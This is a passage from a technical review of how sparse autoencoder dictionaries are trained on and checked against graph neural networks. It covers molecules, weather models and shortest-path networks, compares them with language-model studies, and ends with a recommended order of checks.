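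where the random graphs keep every node's number of neighbours. After scaling, the scores lie between −1 and 1 and form the graph's significance profile. The GNNs learned to predict this profile for graphs from 23 synthetic generators.

Vieira and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if all eight signs were right and the error was at most a quarter of the range. A GIN met this standard on all 349 test graphs from one generator of clustered networks, but on none of the 349 random regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, as in the ring and the triangles. Vieira and colleagues attribute this failure to the WL bound.

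A simpler explanation may be that a random regular graph is already typical of the random graphs used for comparison, so its true profile should be mostly noise, which the scaling magnifies. The same applies to Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible link is equally likely. The GIN was also wrong for all 349 of those, although the colouring test can distinguish almost all such graphs.

On real networks, predicting the profile directly gave median errors 52–80% lower than predicting the counts first. The predicted profiles often identified the right generator even when their values were inaccurate. A GNN can apparently classify a network's type and infer roughly which motifs are common. A dictionary feature that correlates with the number of triangles might therefore represent a type of network without locating any triangles.

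### Neighbours with similar embeddings

Even when embeddings contain a pattern, researchers may have far fewer examples of it than the number of nodes suggests. For $n$ graphs with $m$ nodes each and an average correlation $\rho$ between nodes of the same graph, the effective number of samples for estimating an average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30 atoms of a molecule are worth only about two independent samples.

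In MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone test, about one node in 10,000 was inside a storm. Three years of six-hourly data contain roughly 18,000 positive nodes, but these come from at most a few hundred storms, and one long-lived hurricane can contribute over a hundred nodes. Resampling whole storms instead of nodes therefore gives more reliable error bars for the F1 score. Pooled embeddings have a milder form of this problem, since the 32,054 molecules in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* have only 18,650 distinct scaffolds.

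Message passing itself also makes neighbours more alike. Give one node of the six-node ring the value 1 and the others 0, and let each round replace every value with the average of the node and its two neighbours:

| Rounds | Marked node | Next to it | Two steps away | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.161 |

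This is oversmoothing. After ten rounds, the colouring test would still separate the marked node from the others, because it depends only on whether nodes differ. An SAE's training loss also depends on the size of the difference. Replacing all six values with their average, 0.167, would cause a squared error of at most 0.00003 per node, so a feature for the marked node would barely reduce the loss. A probe could still find the difference by using a large weight, if there were little noise.

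Real networks don't have to smooth this much. GraphCast, for example, adds each round's update to a node's old vector instead of replacing it. Learned weights can also enlarge differences that smoothing has shrunk.

A pattern spreads to neighbouring nodes before the differences between nodes disappear. In the table, the marked node and its two neighbours have equal values after one round, so a feature for the mark would be active at all three. If GraphCast's cyclone feature is active over an area wider than the storm, this spreading could be one reason.

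### Patterns that always occur together

If embeddings contain clear, well-separated features, the dictionary that describes them can be unique, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each embedding is an exact sum of at most $K$ active features out of $M$, that the features' directions don't overlap too much, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that rebuilds all the embeddings must then have more features or keep more of them active. If it has fewer features, it must keep at least $2K$ active for some inputs.

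Chemistry rules out some combinations of patterns, and training can merge patterns that always occur together. In a dataset whose only rings are benzene rings, every ring atom is an aromatic carbon and vice versa. If the network represents "in a ring" by (1, 0) and "aromatic carbon" by (0, 1), both always with strength 1, every such atom has the embedding (1, 1). The true dictionary reconstructs this embedding with two active features and an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so training favors the merged feature.

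Varying the strengths isn't enough to fix this. If both strengths vary independently between 1 and 2, a dictionary needs two features to rebuild every point. But the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which each mix "ring" and "aromatic carbon", also rebuild every point exactly, and their L1 penalty is 25% lower for every input.

Adding cyclohexane, a ring without aromatic carbons, gives some atoms the embedding (1, 0). The dictionary can now learn the ring direction, but a TopK SAE with one active feature would still do best with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The apparent ring feature would not activate on benzene. A chemist looking at its top molecules would probably label it "ring", but a test on all molecules would show that it misses most of the rings in drug-like compounds.

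No dataset can supply the remaining case, an aromatic carbon outside a ring, because aromatic atoms are always in rings. Peng and colleagues treat this kind of hierarchy separately. With suitable data, enough features and the right number active, they prove that a dictionary can learn when the general feature and the specific one are each active. The directions are still ambiguous, because for any $c \geq 0$,

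$$z_r\,(1, 0) + z_a\,(0, 1) = (z_r + c z_a)\,(1, 0) + z_a\,(-c, 1)$$

where $z_r$ and $z_a$ are the strengths of "ring" and "aromatic carbon". Both sides have the same features active at the same atoms. This ambiguity is harmless for labelling, but not for steering. Raising the aromatic feature on the right would also reduce the network's ring signal by an amount that depends on $c$.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two text-embedding models, using 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. The feature for words starting with "a" got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could keep more features active, so overly strict sparsity probably caused it. Nobody has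 run the same test on a GNN.

Pooling makes co-occurrence more common, because two groups only have to be in the same molecule to co-occur. In the SynFlowNet data, for example, halogens and aromatic rings tend to appear together. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem the question of when an SAE with an L1 penalty recovers the true directions and when it merges features that occur together.

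One advantage of studying GNNs is that researchers can often construct graphs in which two patterns occur separately. But as with triangles and squares, this only helps if the network represents the patterns separately.

### Curved families of patterns

All of this assumes that a pattern corresponds to one direction and varies only in strength. Many patterns vary in other ways, such as by the angle between two bonds, the time of day or the stage of vortex shedding. Their embeddings may lie along a curve or a surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, its predictions also changed smoothly.

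A dictionary can capture a whole curve with a small group of features whose directions span it, or it can tile the curve with features that each cover a short stretch. Capturing a circle in a plane takes at least three directions, because SAE activations can't be negative. The red, green and blue directions from the colour example are enough, with at most two active at any point. If only one feature may be active, the dictionary has to tile the circle. Eight evenly spaced directions then leave an average squared error of 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%.

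For time of day, the tiles might be separate features for early morning, late morning and so on. Each would be easy to label, but no single feature would represent time of day. The dictionary's size would determine how many of these features there were.

In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, so that many overlapping features each cover an irregular part of the shape. On synthetic data with known shapes, an SAE with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. It split the shapes among unrelated features when fewer were active, and with many more, redundant features were active at every point.

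Curved patterns could also explain part of the disagreement between training runs. Rotating the red, green and blue directions by 60° gives three new directions that describe the circle equally well, but the best match between the old and new directions has a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries would have no matching features, although both capture the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues studied only language models and synthetic data, but their account also fits the paired features that Hu and colleagues rotated in MeshGraphNet. Vortex shedding repeats in a cycle, so its stage is a position on a circle.

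To find the features that belong to one shape, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. On synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes. Comparing the features' directions isn't enough, because features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. In a vortex simulation, features for successive stages of shedding would be active at the same nodes at different times, so this method might group them without labels.

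## How features are checked, and how this differs from language models

Researchers have a fairly standard routine for checking a dictionary trained on a language model. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, get another language model to describe the feature and score the description, run a benchmark called SAEBench, and steer the model's output. Most of these steps rely on text, so researchers who work with graphs need substitutes.

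### Reading and describing features

People can check a language model feature by reading the passages where it is most active. If fifteen passages are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, a reader can guess what they have in common. For a graph, the equivalent is to draw the nodes where a feature is most active, together with their surroundings. This works for weather maps and for molecules, because chemists can read drawings of molecules. It works less well for a social network, where a group of twenty linked people has no name and may look different each time someone draws it.

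The second step automates the reading with GPT-4o-mini. Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random features from each dictionary and had the model write a short description of each feature from up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated it. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and tried to identify which ones did. The score is the share of texts it classified correctly.

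Testing a description on equal numbers of texts where the feature is active and inactive makes the description look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of texts, and its description correctly classifies 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones. The description scores 0.9, but in a normal collection of texts it would pick out eleven wrong texts for every right one.

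A language model can't read activations on a graph directly, so someone first has to turn them into text. How they do this limits what the model's descriptions of features can mention. For example, the text summaries of ESMFold's pair features may have biased the descriptions towards geometry.

### Exact labels and what they miss

Features are easier to check in graph networks than in language models, because researchers can often compute labels exactly. A SMARTS pattern either matches an atom or doesn't, planted motifs come with a list of their nodes, and weather data has masks for events such as cyclones. Researchers can then compute an F1 score for every feature against every label, without using a language model to judge the match.

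However, a feature outside the list looks meaningless. The knowledge-graph trees for MEGNet had this problem. A longer list reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because there are 112 different connected graphs with six nodes and 11,117 with eight, even before counting different elements or bond types.

*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* checks features against SMARTS patterns. The researchers started with 533 patterns for common chemical groups and added patterns for each atom within them, which gave 2,473. They then recorded each atom in their data with its neighbours and bonds, and kept the 2,483 patterns that occurred in more than ten molecules. A feature matched a pattern if its F1 was at least 0.5 on each of two sets of molecules. Many features still had no explanation.

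Taking labels from the data suits message-passing networks particularly well. After $k$ rounds, a node's embedding depends only on its colour in the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. The colours in a dataset are therefore a complete list of the distinctions a node feature can make there. A researcher could calculate a feature's activation for every colour and look for what the active ones share. However, the list grows quickly with the number of rounds, and it helps little with continuous attributes such as wind speed, which give almost every node its own colour.

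### SAEBench and steering

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) explains each of the eight measures that SAEBench combines. The last column suggests the closest equivalent of each measure for a graph.

| Measure | What it tests in a language model | Equivalent for a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well when reconstructions replace its activations | The GNN's own error with reconstructions in place |
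| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can detect a known concept | The best feature's score on a cyclone mask or SMARTS pattern |
| Feature absorption | Whether a concept's main feature misses cases that other features have taken over | Whether a "ring" feature is silent on benzene |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts where a feature is active | Exact labels |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features removes a misleading cue | Removing halogens as a cue for aromatic rings |
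| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one class's features affects only that class | The ablation ratios for SynFlowNet |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves the others alone | Changing a molecule's predicted polarity but not its size |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject | No obvious equivalent |

In a RAVEL test, for instance, a successful edit leads the model to place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

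The last step, steering, can be easier to judge in a graph network than in a language model, where someone has to read the output and decide whether it changed as intended. GraphCast predicts winds and pressures, which MacMillan and Ouellette could check against physical laws. Steering is harder to test in a network that predicts a single number. Almost any change to the network's activations will move that number, so the size of the effect is informative only when compared with the effects of control edits.

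### The same molecules as strings and as graphs

Molecules allow a fairly direct comparison, because chemical language models take the same compounds as input, written as SMILES strings. One molecule has many valid strings. Ethanol can be CCO, OCC or C(O)C, depending on which atom comes first and the order of the rest. Many models train only on one standard version, called the canonical string. Bonded atoms can also be far apart in the string. In cyclohexane, C1CCCCC1, the two 1s mark a bond between the first carbon and the last.

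Two of these models, MolFormer and SMI-TED, have dictionaries that we can set beside SynFlowNet's.

| | MolFormer | SMI-TED | SynFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | String | String | Graph |
| One embedding for each | Token | Molecule | Molecule |
| Molecules used to train the dictionary | 2.2 million | 5 million | 32,054 |
| Features | 3,072 | 6,144 | 1,024 |
| Active at once | 128 | 80 | 64 on average |

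The MolFormer study trained dictionaries at five of the model's twelve layers. In the early layers, many features tracked position. One was active on carbons and grew stronger towards the end of the string. The researchers counted a feature as position-tracking if its activation had an average correlation of at least 0.6, in either direction, with position in the string. These features became rarer in later layers. Features for an atom in particular surroundings, such as a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen, were prominent in layers 6 and 9. The researchers conclude that features for whole substructures appear in even later layers, but the counts of these features show no clear trend.

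They also rewrote the strings for 20,000 molecules in up to five other orders each. This changed the features more than breaking the strings with errors such as an unclosed ring, even though the rewritten strings describe the same molecules. To test whether position features were responsible, they copied those features' activations from the canonical string into the rewritten one. Doing this in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other features that differed strongly in layers 9 and 12. Copying them in layer 6 as well left only one such feature in layer 9 and none in layer 12.

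Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, also found that order matters more in deeper layers. Their model writes molecules one token at a time. In its first layer, two strings for the same molecule shared about 97% of their active features, but the overlap was lower in deeper layers. Part of the model matches the digits that open and close a ring. Removing one attention head cut the share of valid molecules from nearly 100% to 25%, while removing a random head left it at about 90%.

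A GNN needs none of this machinery, because the bond that closes a ring is an edge like any other and message passing ignores the order of the neighbours. Listing the atoms in a different order only changes the order of the embeddings, so no feature can depend on an atom's place in the list. Even an untrained GNN would therefore pass the rewriting test perfectly.

Position features can still appear if the network receives positions as attributes or always uses the same graph, as with GraphCast's grid-locked features. Notation can also matter. Chemists may write benzene with alternating single and double bonds or with six identical aromatic bonds, and a GNN that takes bond types as attributes gets different input in each case.

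SMI-TED is the closer match to SynFlowNet, because its dictionary also describes whole molecules. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* compares the best feature's F1 score with the best neuron's for each of 14 chemical groups. The features' largest gains were for rare groups. For nitrates, which occur in 0.1% of the training molecules, the best feature scored 1.000 and the best neuron 0.056. For cyanamides, the scores were 0.667 and 0.030. The comparison favours the dictionary, which had eight times as many features to choose from as there were neurons. The test may also have included only a few cyanamides, since a small sample could easily produce a score of two thirds.

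SMI-TED can turn an edited embedding back into a molecule, so the researchers could run the kind of test that the lost checkpoint ruled out for SynFlowNet. Setting one feature to zero removed a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) and kept the molecule's core, but it also added a five-carbon chain where the carbonyl had been. The researchers give examples but no success rate. In another test, a toxicity classifier performed equally well on features and on neurons, with an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.60, but it used only 19 features compared with 213 neurons.

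Explanations based on a few features need to be checked. The MolFormer researchers trained probes for 21 drug properties and interpreted the most heavily weighted features for four of them. Removing the top three features hardly changed the probes' performance, which dropped substantially only after hundreds were removed, so the features they interpreted account for little of the predictions.

### Dictionaries with random parts

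Several studies of language models have questioned whether the usual scores show that a dictionary has learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 features on the model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the probe. Causal editing is measured with the RAVEL test.

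| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random, fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random, fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fixed random decoder scored within 0.03 of the trained dictionary on the probe because, with so many features, some will match a concept by chance. Exact labels don't prevent these chance matches in a graph dictionary.

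The second row looks the most damaging, since that dictionary also scored 0.88 for its descriptions, against 0.90 for the trained one. But its directions had more freedom than "close to random" suggests. Each one had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction $r$. If a true feature $f$ is perpendicular to $r$, as it nearly always is in 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary can learn

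$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. This dictionary could therefore learn a good deal. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the highest possible cosine is 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.681 and the probe score to 0.637, so much of the doubt remains.

The fully trained dictionaries were still better in most comparisons. The 30 comparisons covered three model layers, two kinds of SAE and five random versions of each. The trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on the probe in 21 and on editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

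In their synthetic experiment, some features were much more common than others, and all four designs found almost exclusively the most common ones. This was true even of TopK, which did best and recovered 43% of the features. A dictionary trained on a graph network may therefore miss a rare motif even if its overall scores are good.

### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. To score a feature's description, they marked some tokens in a text and asked a language model whether the feature was active there. For the largest model, descriptions of features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. In a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector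 every time a token appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance.

The two did differ in how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. A graph version could measure the spread over elements, but a benzene feature would have a spread of zero, just like a fluorine feature, because it is active only on carbon even though it depends on structure. It's more informative to test whether a feature distinguishes atoms of the *same* element, much as Liu and colleagues compared residues of the same amino acid in ESMFold.

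However, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and they also found a larger gap in their own smaller models. They cite a study of chess models in which dictionaries recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They stress that their results don't mean dictionaries learn nothing from training.

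The chess study is the closest to the graph work because its labels are exact. A chess model must compute the positions of the pieces from a list of moves, which a model with random weights is unlikely to do. The labels for SynFlowNet, by contrast, were easy to extract from its input.

### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries change with the random seed, which left open what happens to the features that don't recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. For each of a dictionary's 16,384 features, they counted how many of the other dictionaries had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable,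 reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The descriptions of unstable features were more often about word fragments.

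However, the unstable features still had structure. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they covered in one run also fitted the unstable features from other runs. Two dictionaries can describe the same circle with different sets of directions, and something similar seems to happen here. In a synthetic test, 80 features with unrestricted directions reappeared almost every time, while another 20 that all lay in one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

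The share of unstable features fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%. A dictionary trained with a plain L1 penalty and about the same number of active features had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score highly. Training several dictionaries can therefore help distinguish a trained model from a random one when description scores don't. It's less certain that this would work for molecules, because the input contains only a handful of elements and an untrained GNN might produce a stable feature for each.

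With the 0.7 threshold, features can also match by chance in graph networks with narrow layers. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space almost never have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 16-dimensional layers of the cycle-detection networks, about one random pair in 1,100 does. If two dictionaries each had 1,024 random directions in 16 dimensions, about 59% of the features in one would have a match in the other. Researchers should therefore set the threshold by comparing random dictionaries of the same size.

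Learning reproducible features also seems to take more data than getting good benchmark scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, the percentage of features that BatchTopK dictionaries shared with the largest run rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to the largest run's, and most other SAEBench scores had no consistent trend.

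Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching features have the same number in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights, so dictionaries trained with different seeds might share fewer features. SynFlowNet's dictionaries also scored well but reproduced poorly.

### A network with a known algorithm

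It's easier to judge an interpretation if we already know how the network works. GNNs trained on classical algorithms come close to this. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a network that finds shortest paths from a source node. The standard method, Bellman-Ford, repeatedly updates each node's distance:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u} \,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

Here $u$ runs over $v$'s neighbours and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between them. Suppose the edges from the source to A and B have lengths 2 and 7, and the edge between A and B has length 3. The source starts with a distance of 0, and A and B start with 1,000. After one round, A's distance is 2 and B's is 7. After the second, B's distance is 5, because the route through A is shorter.

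This is message passing with a minimum in place of a sum. He and colleagues used a two-layer network and a training method that earlier work had proved would make the network learn Bellman-Ford. They trained the network on graphs of up to six nodes, and it worked on graphs of up to 200.

Their tool, also called MINAR, looks for a circuit, a small set of connections between neurons that does the work. It first runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but wrong attributes. For a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the score is

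$$\left|\,\text{average of } (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\,\right|$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the outputs differ. This estimates the effect of the connection without removing it. The average runs over nodes and graphs, since a GNN uses the same neurons at every node. MINAR then joins high-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output.

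It found the ten connections that theory predicts out of 18,240. With only these ten, the network had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without them, the error rose to about 21,900. This is a strong result, but the test was fairly easy because training had penalised large weights so heavily that picking the largest ones found the same circuit.

A second network was more revealing. It had to find shortest paths and also determine which nodes the source could reach within two steps. It classified every test node correctly on the second task, but MINAR showed that it had no separate method for it. The output was

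$$-0.2927 \times (\text{distance neuron}) + 2.6463$$

so the network called a node reachable if that neuron's value was below about 9. Graphs with very long edges might therefore fool it, although the test graphs didn't.

He and colleagues also applied MINAR to a denser network trained on seven algorithms. Circuits for the three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped considerably, as did those for three tasks related to depth-first search. There was no independent answer to check these circuits against, and this network was far from perfect on some of the tasks.

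MINAR works with neurons, and He and colleagues didn't train a dictionary. Training one on the same networks would be a good test of SAEs. The shortest-path network has to store a distance at each node, so ideally one feature would increase with distance. Separate features for near, mid-range and distant nodes could reconstruct the embeddings just as well but would obscure the algorithm. In the second network, a feature might match "reachable" perfectly and lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network computes reachability independently of distance.

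### An order of checks for a graph dictionary

Many graph dictionaries are small enough to train repeatedly, which makes most of the following checks practical. By comparison, each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on an A100 processor. The checks that could change the whole plan come first.

1. Try the method on a network with planted motifs or a known algorithm. If it can't find the right answer there, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.
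2. Choose the labels and set aside test data before looking at any features. Keep each molecular scaffold or storm entirely in one set.
3. Replace the network's embeddings with their reconstructions and measure how much its predictions suffer. Count the active and dead features too.
4. Score features on all the test data, not only on their strongest activations. Compare the best ones with neurons, principal components and simple calculations from the input, allowing each method the same number of candidates.
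5. Repeat the scoring with an untrained network and with a dictionary of fixed random directions. The untrained network measures what comes from the input and the architecture, and the random dictionary measures what comes from having many features to choose from.
6. Train at least five dictionaries with different seeds. Check whether the same labels recur as well as the same directions.
7. Change the feature inside the network, add back the reconstruction error and run the remaining layers. Compare the effect with random changes of the same size and with changes to other features that are equally active at the same nodes.
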